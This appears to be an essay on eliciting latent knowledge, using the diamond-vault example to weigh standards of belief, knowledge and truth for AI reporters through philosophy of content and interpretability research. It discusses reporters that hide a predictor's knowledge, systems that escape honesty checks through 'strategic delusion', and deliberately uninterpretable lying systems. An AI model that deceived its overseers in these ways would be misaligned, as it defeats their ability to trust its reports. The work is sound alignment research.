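(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

where *a* counts the runs in which the reporter says "diamond" and is right, *b* those in which it says "diamond" and is wrong, *c* those in which it says "no diamond" and is wrong, and *d* those in which it says "no diamond" and is right.

| Reporter | Says "diamond" when it is there | Says "diamond" when it is gone | Correlation |
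|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 900 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 0.76 |
| Direct translator | 900 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 0.94 |
| Truth-teller | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 1.00 |

All three do perfectly on adherence and differ only in sensitivity. The measure ranks the direct translator above the human simulator without anyone having to say what the predictor believes, which is a real advantage. But it would also rank a reporter that corrected some of the predictor's mistakes above the direct translator, so Demski's definition of knowledge leads to a standard of truth.

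One of Demski's proposals shows how such a reporter would work. It answers a question about X by computing

P_h(X | trace),

where the trace is the complete record of the predictor's computation, including its inputs, and P_h is the probability that someone with human starting beliefs would reach by perfect reasoning. Suppose the sensor reads two grams too much for all 4 heavy fakes, and by accident for 1 of the 900 real diamonds. After seeing the reading, a perfect reasoner who knew these rates would give a probability of 4/5 that the diamond is gone. This reporter would say "no diamond" in the runs where the direct translator says "diamond".

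Demski admits that the proposal is a bit absurd, since it amounts to asking people to study the predictor and work out what they can. The argument for it is that if people could come to trust a better reporter by thinking about it long enough, perfect human reasoning would already have taken that reporter's answers into account. A reporter that did better than perfect human reasoning would, as far as people could tell, just be lucky.

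Philosophers have several objections to Nozick's definition. Arló-Costa (2006), reviewing Sherrilyn Roush's book *Tracking Truth*, describes a revival of the idea and Roush's attempt to repair some of its alleged defects. Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, presents thirteen counterexamples. Wolff (1998), in *Philosophical Explanations*, mentions the odd consequence that someone can know "*p* and *q*" without knowing *q*. Nozick pointed this out himself, but many critics consider it reason enough to reject the definition.

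That consequence would cause trouble for a reporter. Suppose the statement "The lights are on and no perfect fake has replaced the diamond" is false in 1,000 runs, in 990 because the lights are off and in 10 because there is a perfect fake. The predictor always detects that the lights are off and never detects a perfect fake. It therefore accepts the whole statement in only 1 per cent of the runs where the statement is false, but accepts "no perfect fake has replaced the diamond" in every run where that part is false. So it tracks the whole statement well but doesn't track the part that matters to the owner. Replacing "would" with conditional probability doesn't remove the problem.

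Demski can reply that the owner needs a reporter they can trust, not a theory of the word "knowledge". This answers many of the philosophers' objections. But somebody would still have to establish the correlation separately for each kind of question, including questions about fakes that nobody has thought of yet.

### Judging statements by truth alone

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) arrive at a standard of truth by asking what rules a society should set for AI systems that talk to the public. They distinguish truthfulness from honesty much as Friedl and colleagues do, and they also call a system *undeluded* if it believes only what is true.

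A system that is honest and undeluded is also truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. In a fooled run, the vault with a direct translator is honest but deluded, so its answer is false.

Evans and colleagues would have outsiders check whether a system's statements are true, rather than whether the system believes them. Their main reason is that belief is hard to verify. A developer who wanted a system to lie undetected could make it very difficult to interpret, perhaps even designing it so that the idea of belief hardly applies. Training could also produce such a system without any bad intent, if systems that escaped the honesty checks earned more reward.

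It may also be unclear *whose* beliefs count. Evans and colleagues imagine a company spokesperson who sincerely says something that other staff know to be false. People might fairly say that the company lied, although the spokesperson didn't. In the vault, a human simulator is rather like that spokesperson, and the predictor is like the better-informed staff. A defender of a standard of belief can answer that the predictor's beliefs are the ones that count. That answer works when the two parts are easy to separate, but Evans and colleagues expect future networks of AI systems to be much more tangled.

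They also describe "strategic delusion". If a system has to be honest but gains from saying something false, it can do both by coming to believe the falsehood. Training might encourage this by accident, or a developer might arrange it on purpose. Suppose the vault's owner rewards reassuring answers and trains the predictor and reporter together. If the predictor falsely believed that a thief was outside the building, its forecast would usually be wrong, so training would tend to correct the belief. But believing that a perfect fake is the real diamond wouldn't make the forecast any worse, because the two look the same on camera. So the predictor is most exposed to strategic delusion about the thefts that already fool it.

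Because perfect truthfulness would be too much to demand, Evans and colleagues propose that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. An assessor would consider what information the system had, how well AI systems of the time understand the subject, and how much certainty the subject calls for, but not why the system made the statement. It would be unfair to penalise a system for a false statement that all the available information supported.

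This standard separates the 10 fooled runs by type of fake. In the 6 runs with perfect fakes, all the evidence pointed to a diamond, so the answer "diamond" is false but excusable. In the 4 runs with heavy fakes, the system had the sensor reading, so the answer is negligent if other AI systems of the time would have understood that reading. The direct translator reports the predictor's belief equally faithfully in all 10 runs, but under this standard it would then be at fault in 4 of them.

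Evans and colleagues think that certifying some systems as honest could be a useful part of a wider standard, though their best guess is that enforcing honesty alone would be insufficient. They also say that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest. That is plausible for a system that is never wrong, but one that is right most of the time can still be dishonest. The human simulator, for example, gives true answers in 960 of the 1,000 runs but reports none of the 30 thefts that the predictor detected.

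The argument from verification is strongest when outsiders can check the facts more easily than the system's beliefs. They often can for a chatbot's claims about history or the law. But the owner of the vault wants a reporter because the owner can't tell whether the diamond is there. Evans and colleagues recognise the general difficulty, and compare it to a hunter-gatherer trying to assess the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. They suggest, among other things, having other AI systems help people check claims, and building systems transparent enough for something like a lie-detector test. Such a test would measure belief, so their programme may need the concept of belief for the hardest questions, though they hoped to avoid it.

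Later researchers have mostly given truth a smaller role. The MASK benchmark and the other lie-detection work of 2025 and 2026 compare a model's statements with its beliefs, even though those beliefs are hard to determine. Friedl and colleagues, whose goal is honesty, still treat truth as something to reward. If an infallible video review checks every decision a referee makes, and the referee earns a reward for each correct one, the referee's best policy is always to make the call that seems most likely to be correct. These calls will all be honest, even though some will be wrong. So training can reward true answers even when the goal is honest ones, provided that whoever gives the rewards knows the truth.

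### Correlations that break and reporters that think for themselves

The correlation between a reporter's answers and the facts depends partly on the reporter's surroundings, which can change. Demski warns that a high correlation in training is not the same as a high correlation once the whole system is running. Suppose the thieves become better forgers. In the next 1,000 runs, the diamond stays in only 500, fakes fool the predictor in 410, and the predictor recognises the other 90 thefts. The direct translator still says "diamond" 910 times and "no diamond" 90 times, as it did before, but the correlation between its answers and the facts has fallen from 0.94 to 0.31.

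If the owner had tested the translator only on runs without convincing fakes, the correlation would have been 1. To get a trustworthy figure, a tester would have had to know in advance which tricks the thieves would use. The translator hasn't changed, and it reports the predictor's view as faithfully as before. This faithfulness might also fail in new conditions, and it is no easier to test, but better forgers alone aren't enough to break it.

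The other difficulty arises with any reporter that is right when the predictor is wrong. In the runs with a heavy fake, the predictor concludes that the diamond is there. If the reporter says "no diamond" because of the extra two grams, it has formed a belief of its own. The owner then has to find out whether the reporter says what it believes, which is the original problem with the reporter in the predictor's place.

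Someone who cares only about truth may not mind where the conclusion comes from. But training the predictor to use the sensor reading is a simpler way to get the true answer than building a reporter that overrules the predictor. The predictor would then believe that the diamond was gone, and the direct translator would report this.

It is also hard to say how much reasoning such a reporter should do. Demski notes that a perfect reasoner could take a plan and work out detailed consequences that the predictor never considered, although eliciting latent knowledge requires only what the predictor already knows. Nobody has a clear way to specify just enough reasoning to translate the predictor's knowledge without adding to it. At the extreme, the reporter would extract the plan and the footage from the trace and solve the whole problem itself, without using the predictor's conclusions.

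### Where the standards disagree

This table shows which answers each standard accepts. The last two rows are cases that don't occur in the 1,000 runs as originally described.

| What happens | Runs | Report belief | Don't hide knowledge | Tell the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays | 900 | "diamond" | "diamond" | "diamond" |
| Theft in full view | 60 | "no diamond" | "no diamond" | "no diamond" |
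| Hidden theft that the predictor recognises | 30 | "no diamond" | "no diamond" | "no diamond" |
| Perfect fake | 6 | "diamond" | either | "no diamond" |
| Fake that is two grams too heavy | 4 | "diamond" | either | "no diamond" |
| False alarm: the predictor thinks a safe diamond is gone | – | "no diamond" | either | "diamond" |
| Real theft that the predictor thinks 70 per cent likely | – | "no diamond" | arguably either | "no diamond" |

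The standards agree in 990 runs if the predictor's correct beliefs in those runs count as knowledge, but under Nozick's definition they may not. Suppose the diamond is safe today, but any thief who came would have left a perfect fake. The predictor would have believed the diamond was there even if it had been stolen, so by the sensitivity condition it doesn't know that the diamond is there. The test for hidden knowledge would therefore allow the answer "no diamond" even though the diamond is safe.

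The disagreement has little practical effect for the 6 perfect fakes, because the reporter can't distinguish them from real diamonds. It matters for the 4 heavy fakes, where the owner has to choose between a report that reveals what the predictor misses and one that gives the diamond's location correctly.

Both rows for fakes assume that the predictor is mistaken. If its diamond state instead means "a diamond or a convincing fake", its belief is true, and a reporter that answers "diamond" when shown a fake has mistranslated that belief.

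## What is lost if a state means whatever sets it off

Whether the predictor is mistaken about a fake depends on what its diamond state means. If a state means whatever sets it off, every state is true whenever it occurs, so the predictor can never be wrong about anything. The rule is still an obvious suggestion. Smoke means fire because fires cause smoke, and perhaps the diamond state means that the diamond is in the vault because a diamond there puts the predictor in that state. An engineer could also apply the rule by logging when the state occurs, without asking anyone to interpret it.

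### A cow on a dark night

Suppose somebody walking past a field on a dark night sees a cow and thinks "there's a horse". Horses usually cause this thought, but cows cause it too when the light is bad. If the thought means whatever causes it, then it means "there's a horse, or a cow on a dark night", and the walker is right. But the walker is wrong, so a theory of meaning has to explain why the thought means horses and not cows.

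This is the disjunction problem, named after the "or" in the unwanted meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces its best-known form to Jerry Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984), which discusses theories that Dennis Stampe and Fred Dretske had developed at the University of Wisconsin. Stampe and Dretske wanted to say what makes one thing represent another without using words such as "means" or "intends", which would assume what they were trying to explain. Causes are attractive for this purpose. A photograph of an identical twin resembles both twins equally, but it is a photograph of the one who stood in front of the camera.

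Fodor argues that if a situation becomes a representation's truth condition by causing it, the representation can have a truth condition only when it is true. Let R be a representation and S the situation that would make it true. If S has this role because it caused R, then S must have happened, since nothing merely possible causes anything. But if S happened, R is true.

Fodor rejects the reply that R means S because S usually causes it, and that R is false when something else, T, causes it. He argues that R correlates better with "S or T" than with S alone. If correlation gives R its meaning, then R means "S or T" and is not in error when T causes it. For example, over the 1,000 runs, the diamond state has a correlation of 0.94 with the diamond's being in the vault and of exactly 1 with "a diamond, or a fake that fools the predictor".

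Keeping fakes out of the vault would not help, because Fodor's argument also counts what *would* set the state off. He uses Dretske's example of a planet that has both water and a different liquid, XYZ, where someone learns the word "water" only from samples of XYZ. Dretske accepts that this person's concept covers both liquids, because real water would also have prompted the word. Similarly, if a predictor has never encountered a fake, its diamond state already covers any fake that would set that state off.

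Fodor thought causal theories were the best hope for a science of belief. But he also thought they had no good explanation of false belief, and he was willing to consider that, in a certain sense, false belief is impossible.

Dretske also saw that causes alone were not enough. In "Misrepresentation" (1986) he distinguished natural meaning from functional meaning. Natural meaning can't be false. In this sense, Colleen's spots mean that she has measles only if she does have measles. If a faulty wire rings a doorbell when nobody is at the door, the ring does not naturally mean that somebody has pressed the button, but people still take it to mean that because the bell's function is to indicate it. Feser (2010), summarising Dretske's argument, says that a theory with only natural meaning would be no improvement on a crude causal theory. Fodor and Dretske both proposed remedies that add something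 to the correlation between a state and its causes.

### Why no state is ever false

The simple theory is easy to state exactly. Let W be the set of all runs that could take place. The content of a state s is the set of runs in which it occurs:

C(s) = {w ∈ W : the predictor is in state s in run w}.

A state is true in a run if and only if that run belongs to its content. The proof that no state is ever false then takes two lines:

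1. Suppose the predictor is in state s in run w. Then w belongs to C(s), by the definition of content.
2. So s is true in w, by the definition of truth.

The proof doesn't depend on how skilled the predictor or the thief is, so better training would not change the result. The only runs outside the content of the diamond state are the 90 in which the predictor realises that the diamond has gone. The predictor isn't in the diamond state in any of those runs, so it makes no mistake.

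The theory also can't distinguish between two descriptions that are true in the same runs. Light from the stone forms an image in the camera, the camera turns the image into numbers, and the numbers put the predictor in the diamond state. "Numbers of the kind a diamond produces have arrived" is therefore true in exactly the runs where "the room contains a diamond, or a fake that fools the predictor" is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty in explaining why a person's thought on seeing a dog is about the dog and not about the image on the retina. An owner who asks about a diamond wants to know about a stone in a room, but the simple theory doesn't settle whether the predictor has any beliefs about stones.

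### The same difficulty with signals

The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed a more refined account of meaning for animal signals, and it runs into the same trouble. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Skyrms measures the information in a call by how much it changes the probability of each possible situation. For a signal σ and situations S₁ to Sₙ, the informational content is a list of numbers:

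I(σ) = ⟨ log₂ [P(S₁ | σ) / P(S₁)], …, log₂ [P(Sₙ | σ) / P(Sₙ)] ⟩.

A positive number means the signal makes the situation more likely, a negative number means the signal makes it less likely, and −∞ means the signal rules it out. Skyrms then says that the signal's propositional content, the part that can be true or false, is the disjunction of all the situations the signal doesn't rule out.

We can treat the diamond state as a signal and work out its list. There are four situations, with these probabilities: the diamond stays (0.90), a thief takes it in full view (0.06), the predictor recognises a hidden theft (0.03), and a fake fools the predictor (0.01). Given the diamond state, the probability that the diamond stayed is 900/910, and the probability of a fake is 10/910. The list is

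⟨0.14, −∞, −∞, 0.14⟩.

The first and last entries are equal even though real diamonds are 90 times as common as fakes. The state always occurs in both situations, so it raises both probabilities by the same factor. Nothing in the list distinguishes the diamond from the fake, so the propositional content is "the diamond stays or a fake fools the predictor".

Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, shows that no signal can be false on this account. For a signal to be false in a situation Sₓ, two conditions would have to hold:

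- The signal rules out Sₓ, so P(Sₓ | σ) = 0.
- At least once, an animal sends the signal when Sₓ obtains.

Skyrms identifies probabilities with actual frequencies, so the first condition implies that no animal ever sends the signal when Sₓ obtains, which contradicts the second condition. Vervets sometimes give the leopard call when they see a cheetah. On Skyrms's account, the call therefore means "a leopard or a cheetah", although most people would say the monkey has made a mistake.

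If we relaxed the requirement and said that a signal means *p* when it makes the chance of not-*p* very small, the choice of limit would decide which states are about the diamond, and there is no obvious reason to prefer any particular limit. With a limit of 2 per cent, the diamond state would mean "the diamond is in the vault", because the chance that the diamond has gone is 1.1 per cent. The state would then be false in the 10 runs with a fake, as it should be. With a limit of 5 per cent, the forecast of a diamond on video would mean the same thing, since the diamond has gone in 4.3 per cent of the runs with that forecast. With a limit of 1 per cent, neither state would mean it.

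Birch reports two objections that Dretske had already made to this repair. The first is that if a signal carries the information that *p* and the information that *q*, it should also carry the information that *p* and *q*. Suppose an owner has two independent vaults, and both predictors are in the diamond state. Under the 2 per cent limit, each state means that the diamond in its vault is safe. But the chance that at least one diamond is gone is 1 − (900/910)², or about 2.2 per cent, so together the two states don't mean that both diamonds are safe.

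The second objection is that information can be lost along a chain of signals. Suppose a lamp comes on to show that the predictor is in the diamond state, but 1 per cent of the times it comes on, it does so by accident and the predictor is not in that state. The lamp then carries the information that the predictor is in the diamond state, and the state carries the information that the diamond is safe. But when the lamp is on, the chance that the diamond is safe is only 0.99 × 0.989, or about 97.9 per cent, so the lamp doesn't carry the information that the diamond is safe.

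In the vault example, the meaning of the state would also depend on how good the thieves are. With the better forgers described earlier, fakes account for 410 of the 910 runs in which the predictor is in the diamond state, so the chance that the diamond is gone in those runs rises to 45 per cent. The state would then stop meaning "the diamond is in the vault" and would again be true in every run, just as the predictor began making far more mistakes.

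Birch keeps the strict requirement and ties a signal's content to the information it would carry in better conditions than the actual ones. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao also conclude that information alone is not enough where false content matters, and add a notion of function.

A theory can allow for some errors without solving the disjunction problem. Suppose it says that the diamond state is false when a power surge sets it off, but still includes fakes in the state's content. The predictor can then be wrong, but not when a fake sets the state off. Birch calls error and disjunction two sides of the same coin "in a sense", and notes that several authors consider the disjunction problem broader.

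### Two reporters that shorten what they read

In the vault, the direct translator reads the diamond state, which occurs in 910 runs. The human simulator reads a different state, the predictor's forecast that the video will show a diamond, which occurs in 940 runs. Both are real states of the predictor, and under the simple theory both have disjunctive contents.

| State of the predictor | Runs | Content under the simple theory | Who reads it | Runs in which "diamond" is wrong |
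|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond state | 910 | a diamond, or a fake that fools the predictor | Direct translator | 10 |
| Forecast of a diamond on video | 940 | a diamond, or a theft the video does not show | Human simulator | 40 |

If the state means "diamond", the predictor is wrong in the 10 runs with a fake, and the direct translator passes on its mistake. If the state instead means whatever sets it off, the predictor is right in those runs, because "a diamond, or a fake that fools the predictor" is true. The translator now makes the mistake, by shortening that disjunction to "diamond". A fully faithful reporter would state the whole disjunction and would never say anything false.

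So the standards of belief and truth can no longer conflict. If all the predictor's beliefs are true, a reporter that accurately states them can't say anything false. The truth-teller is still more informative, since in a run with a fake it says that there is no diamond, while the faithful reporter says only that there is either a diamond or a fake. But the owner gains very little from this agreement, because they asked whether the diamond was in the vault, and the predictor has no belief about that in any of the 910 runs.

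The simple theory also shrinks the difference between the direct translator and the human simulator. Under this theory, both read a true state and leave out the second half of its content, although their faults had seemed different in kind. The human simulator leaves out 40 runs, compared with 10 for the direct translator.

The case for reporting beliefs relied on a contrast between two vaults that give identical answers, one with a weak predictor and the other with a stronger predictor and a human simulator. The weak predictor's diamond state occurs in 940 runs, so on this view it means "a diamond, or a theft the video does not show". The stronger predictor's forecast of a diamond on video has the same content. Both reporters shorten that content in the same way, so we can no longer say that the first vault is mistaken and the second is hiding something. The only difference left is that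 the second predictor has a further state, which its reporter ignores.

The simple theory also changes how we explain the planner's choices. We would naturally say that the system went ahead with a plan because it mistook a fake for the diamond. On the simple theory, the system made no mistake. It correctly expected a diamond or a fake and went ahead anyway, which makes it sound as if it didn't care which.

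### What the human simulator throws away

The predictor's further internal state in the second vault matters because it distinguishes the 30 hidden thefts that the predictor recognises from the 900 safe runs. The human simulator answers "diamond" in both groups, so it discards that distinction.

Information theory can measure the loss. The mutual information between a reporter's answer and the facts is the amount by which the answer reduces uncertainty about them, in bits. Before any answer, the uncertainty about whether the diamond is in the vault is 0.47 bits. The truth-teller's answers remove all of it, the direct translator's remove 0.39 bits, and the human simulator's remove 0.23. These figures depend only on how often each answer occurs with each outcome, so calculating them requires no theory of content.

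The simple theory can even support a fairly strong objection to the human simulator. The predictor's state when it recognises a hidden theft never occurs while the diamond is in the vault, so the state's content excludes the diamond being there. An owner could forbid any answer that the predictor's state excludes. The human simulator would break this rule in 30 runs and the direct translator in none. This useful difference between the two reporters doesn't require the predictor to have any false beliefs.

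But the amount of information in an answer doesn't determine what the answer means. A reporter could read the diamond state and swap the words, saying "no diamond" in the 910 runs and "diamond" in the other 90. Its answers would carry the same 0.39 bits as the direct translator's, and someone who knew about the swap could learn as much from them. In ordinary English, though, they would be wrong in 990 runs and right only in the 10 where a fake has fooled the predictor. To say which reporter is accurate, we need to know what the words and the diamond state mean.

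A statement can leave out information without being false. A farmer who knows there is a horse in the field and says "there's an animal in the field" has left something out but hasn't lied. The human simulator's "diamond" wouldn't be false either if it meant "a diamond, or a theft the video does not show". The complaint that it contradicts the predictor depends on "diamond" having its ordinary English meaning.

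The simple theory, that a state means whatever sets it off, makes it hard to explain how people who watch the video can be wrong about the 40 thefts. They say "diamond" in all 940 runs, including the thefts. If the word also means whatever sets it off, the human simulator's answer is true in all 940 runs. To count the people as wrong, we have to let a human word be false on some of the occasions when people use it, and the simple theory doesn't allow this for the predictor's states.

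### Translating by way of reality

The same gap is present in the original definition of the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues translate by way of reality, but they don't say what makes a state of either net correspond to it. The simple theory could fill the gap, since it pairs each state with the runs in which it occurs. Here is what happens if we use it for both nets and translate one of the 30 hidden thefts that the predictor recognises:

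1. The predictor's state occurs in those 30 runs and no others, so it corresponds to those 30 runs.
2. A person watching the video in any of those runs believes that the diamond is in the vault. This belief occurs in 940 runs, including all 30, so it corresponds to a set that contains them.
3. The human belief that matches the predictor's state is therefore "the diamond is in the vault".

Under the simple theory, the translator that meets the definition of the direct translator is the human simulator. It answers "diamond" in a run where the predictor knows the diamond is gone.

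To get the intended answer, the human belief has to correspond only to the 900 runs in which the diamond is there. People hold that belief in 940 runs, so it is false in 40 of them. The definition therefore needs a theory that lets people be wrong, because otherwise the two reporters will not differ. The theory must also let the predictor be wrong if the direct translator is to report the predictor's mistakes.

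Christiano and colleagues say that a better philosophical understanding of the correspondence is one possible approach to the whole problem, although they aren't sure it is necessary. Without that understanding, they can still look for failures in cases like the 30 hidden thefts, where everyone agrees that the reporter should say "no diamond". But for the 10 successful fakes, the right report depends on what the correspondence is.

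The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a later description of its research, sets out to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will "actually" remain from cases where it predicts that somebody will tamper with the cameras or substitute a fake. The distinction can be drawn if the predictor foresees the substitution. If the fake fools the predictor, the predictor is in the same state as when the diamond remains, so under the simple theory there is no separate state of predicting that the diamond will "actually" remain.

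### Truth by choice of dictionary

The simple theory gives each state a fixed content and makes it true whenever it occurs. A reporter can also make states come out true by choosing its own dictionary. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns objects to names and sets of objects to general terms. If any interpretation is allowed, the sentences in any consistent set in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", can all be true under a single interpretation. This follows from Gödel's completeness theorem.

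Training a reporter is partly a search for such a dictionary, one that pairs people's words with parts of the predictor so that their answers about the vault come out true. Suppose people label 1,000 runs by watching the videos, and answer "diamond" in 940. If the dictionary pairs "the diamond is in the vault" with the diamond state, 970 of the answers come out true. The other 30 come out false because the predictor recognises thefts that the videos hide. If the dictionary pairs the same sentence with the forecast of a diamond on video, all 1,000 come out true. Training that rewards agreement will favour the second dictionary, even if the reporter translates perfectly by the dictionary it has.

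For each question, a more extreme reporter could work out what people would say and then build a new dictionary that made their answer true. It would technically be translating the predictor's states, but the predictor would have no influence on the answers.

Penalising complicated dictionaries and adding more labelled runs would remove many of the strange dictionaries, but not one that fits people's answers for a simple reason, such as one based on the predictor's forecast of the video. The owner wants truth under the *intended* interpretation, where "diamond" is paired with the predictor's representation of diamonds. Logic takes that interpretation as given and doesn't explain what makes it the intended one.

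### When any network matches any algorithm

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks change a state and see what the network does, which is a stricter test than logging when the state occurs. Suppose someone thinks a network follows a particular algorithm, with a variable for whether the diamond has gone. They run the network on one input, replace the part of its activity that supposedly holds the variable with the corresponding activity from a run on another input, and let the computation continue. If the output changes as it would in the algorithm, this is evidence that the network implements the algorithm. The general framework is called causal abstraction.

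A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that redescribes the network's activity in new coordinates. The map is a kind of dictionary, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if it can be as complicated as anyone likes. They prove that any algorithm can then match any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

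- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Every layer of the network keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- For every layer and every output, some setting of the layer would produce that output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers to the task.

The second and third assumptions show why so much freedom is a problem. If a layer preserves everything about the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input from it. If every desired output can also be produced by some setting of the layer, the map can compute the algorithm itself and select a setting that gives the output the algorithm requires.

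The experiments support this, even for networks that can't do the task and so fail the fifth assumption. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of small language models, and the task of identifying who receives something. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With flexible maps, this algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only at around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the coordinates, came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

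In the same way, someone using a flexible map on the vault predictor could find a variable for "the diamond is in the vault" even if the predictor had never worked out where the diamond was. Christiano and colleagues anticipated a similar problem, warning that when human concepts are very complicated functions of a network's internals, a reporter can "make up" the structure people are looking for. They suggested checking interpretations of different parts of the model against one another and judging in which interpretation the concept was least likely to be invented. They said that a full definition of those checks would be a plausible solution to the whole problem.

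The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited amount of data. Sutter and colleagues compare the map in their proof to extreme overfitting. In one experiment, with a small network that compared pairs of inputs, even the flexible maps matched one of three algorithms only about half the time, apparently because they were still not powerful enough. In another, the learned maps worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences used names that had not appeared in training. So testing a map on unfamiliar cases can expose some false matches. For the vault, these would have to include new kinds of theft, and somebody would need to know what had happened in each case.

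Another precaution is to allow only linear maps. One reason, given in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), is that if a simple linear rule can extract information from a network, later parts of the network can probably use it easily too. According to the paper, researchers had found non-linear representations that carried causal variables in small networks, but there were no known examples in pretrained large language models.

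But linear maps can also find false features. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin *Parasite Features* with an imaginary language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female and has no effect on anything. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction in the model's activity that controls the verb. Swapping the combined coordinate between "the man" and "the woman" then changes the verb, as if the model used gender to choose between "is" and "are". They also found false features of this kind in real models doing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. In the vault, a linear map could combine a record of whether the lights are on with whatever controls the forecast of a diamond, and that record would then seem to carry the predictor's belief about the diamond.

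Suppose researchers avoid these traps and find a coordinate that the predictor actually uses, which is high in the 910 runs of the diamond state and low in the other 90. One labels it "diamond" and another labels it "a diamond, or a fake that fools the predictor". Both expect the same value in every run and the same change in the forecast when someone alters the coordinate, so no intervention on the network can show which label is right.

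## Can causes or training history make a state false?

If no experiment on the network can show whether a state means "diamond" or "a diamond, or a fake that fools the predictor", something outside the network must determine which it means. Philosophers have considered the state's usual cause, the way its causes depend on one another, and the history that produced it.

### The most probable cause

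The simplest fix is to say that a state means whatever causes it most often. Diamonds cause 900 of the 910 occurrences of the diamond state, so under this rule the state means "the diamond is in the vault". It is false in the 10 runs with a fake.

Fodor's objection that "a diamond or a fake" fits the state better still applies, so this rule needs a list of candidates before the counting starts. Even if the list contains only diamonds and fakes, the answer depends on who chooses the plans. Once the vault is in use, the planner may favour plans that fool the predictor. Suppose the predictor then enters the diamond state 400 times, and fakes cause 300 of these. Fakes are now the most common cause, so under this rule the state means "there is a fake in the vault". The predictor is then right about the 300 fakes and mistaken in the 100 runs where the diamond is safe, although nothing inside it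 has changed.

A defender could count every occurrence since the beginning. That gives 1,000 diamonds and 310 fakes, so the state keeps its meaning for now. But if later batches are like this one, fakes will outnumber diamonds by the fifth batch, 1,510 to 1,400. Stopping the count at the end of training would prevent this, but the defender would have to explain why only causes during training matter.

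The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related but more careful account, Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999). It covers only terms for natural kinds, such as dogs or gold, and holds that a mental term refers to the kind that causes it most *reliably*. In the encyclopedia's example, one kind causes a term in four of six encounters, and another causes it in all three of its encounters. The term refers to the second kind, although the first has caused it more often.

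This gives a more stable answer in the vault case. Suppose that every fake is moissanite, a mineral that looks like diamond, and that thieves leave a piece in each of 25 runs. The predictor recognises 15 of the fakes and mistakes the other 10 for diamonds. Moissanite then causes the diamond state 40 per cent of the time and diamond causes it 100 per cent of the time, so the state means "diamond". It still means "diamond" if a planner favours fakes, as long as the predictor recognises some of them. But if every piece of moissanite is a perfect fake, both minerals cause the state 100 per cent of the time. If poor light then made the predictor miss one real diamond, the state would mean "moissanite".

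### Fakes that depend on diamonds

Fodor's own solution ignores frequencies. A fake sets off the diamond state only because diamonds do, and the fake looks like one. Diamonds would set it off even if there were no fakes. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence and developed it most fully in "A Theory of Content" (1990). Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, lists four conditions from that work which are together sufficient for a symbol to have a given meaning. For the diamond state they are:

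1. It is a law that diamonds cause the state.
2. Diamonds actually cause some occurrences of it.
3. If anything else causes the state, its power to do so depends on the power of diamonds to do so, and not the reverse.
4. Things other than diamonds actually cause some occurrences.

The dependence has to hold at a single time, so it doesn't matter which cause came first in training. We can apply the third condition by imagining each connection broken in turn. If the predictor stopped reacting to the glitter of diamonds, fakes would no longer set off the state either, but if it learned to recognise fakes, diamonds still would. The state therefore means "diamond", and the predictor is mistaken in all 10 fooled runs. It is also mistaken in the 300 runs where the planner has found a fake, because the number of fakes doesn't change which connection depends on the other.

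In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins objects that this test breaks the connections in different places. His example is shrews, which make people think of mice because they look like mice. Diamonds and fakes also look alike, and that look causes the state. There are three ways to interfere.

| What changes | Do diamonds still cause the state? | Do fakes still cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor stops reacting to the look | No | No |
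| Diamonds lose the look | No | Yes |
| Fakes lose the look | Yes | No |

To get the result Fodor wants, we have to stop diamonds from causing the state by changing the predictor, but stop fakes from causing it by changing the fakes. If we change the diamonds instead, fakes still cause the state. If we change the predictor in both cases, each causal link depends equally on the other. Cummins admits he has no decisive answer to someone who simply specifies a different change for each case. The complaint is that such a contrived condition doesn't explain why the state means what it does.

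Fodor's principled way to choose is to consider how far each imagined change departs from the actual world. Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* quotes the requirement. There must be a possible world where only diamonds cause the state, and it must be nearer to ours than any world where other things cause it and diamonds don't. Fodor introduced this in reply to Ned Block, who had pointed out that the sounds of the word "cow" could have meant "tree". Similarly, a network trained from a different random starting point might use the same neurons to track the lighting, but that possibility is remote enough to ignore.

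Nearness seems to favour "diamond" as the state's content, since making forgeries slightly worse is a smaller change than making diamonds stop glittering. This argument is most convincing for the 4 fakes that are two grams too heavy, because a little more training could teach the predictor to use the sensor reading. But the other 6 leave no trace, so any change to the predictor that stopped them from causing the state would also stop diamonds from causing it.

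The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, the minerals jadeite and nephrite, which people once couldn't tell apart and called jade. Anything that stopped jadeite from causing the thought of jade would also have stopped nephrite from causing it, and vice versa. By Fodor's conditions, the thought therefore means neither mineral. It doesn't mean "jade" either, since breaking its connection with one mineral would break its connection with jade. If diamonds and the perfect fakes are related in the same way, the conditions give the diamond state no content. The state is then neither right nor wrong in any of the 10 fooled runs, including the 4 with heavy fakes, because the same state occurs in all of them. Fodor's conditions are only meant to be sufficient, so the state could still have content under another account.

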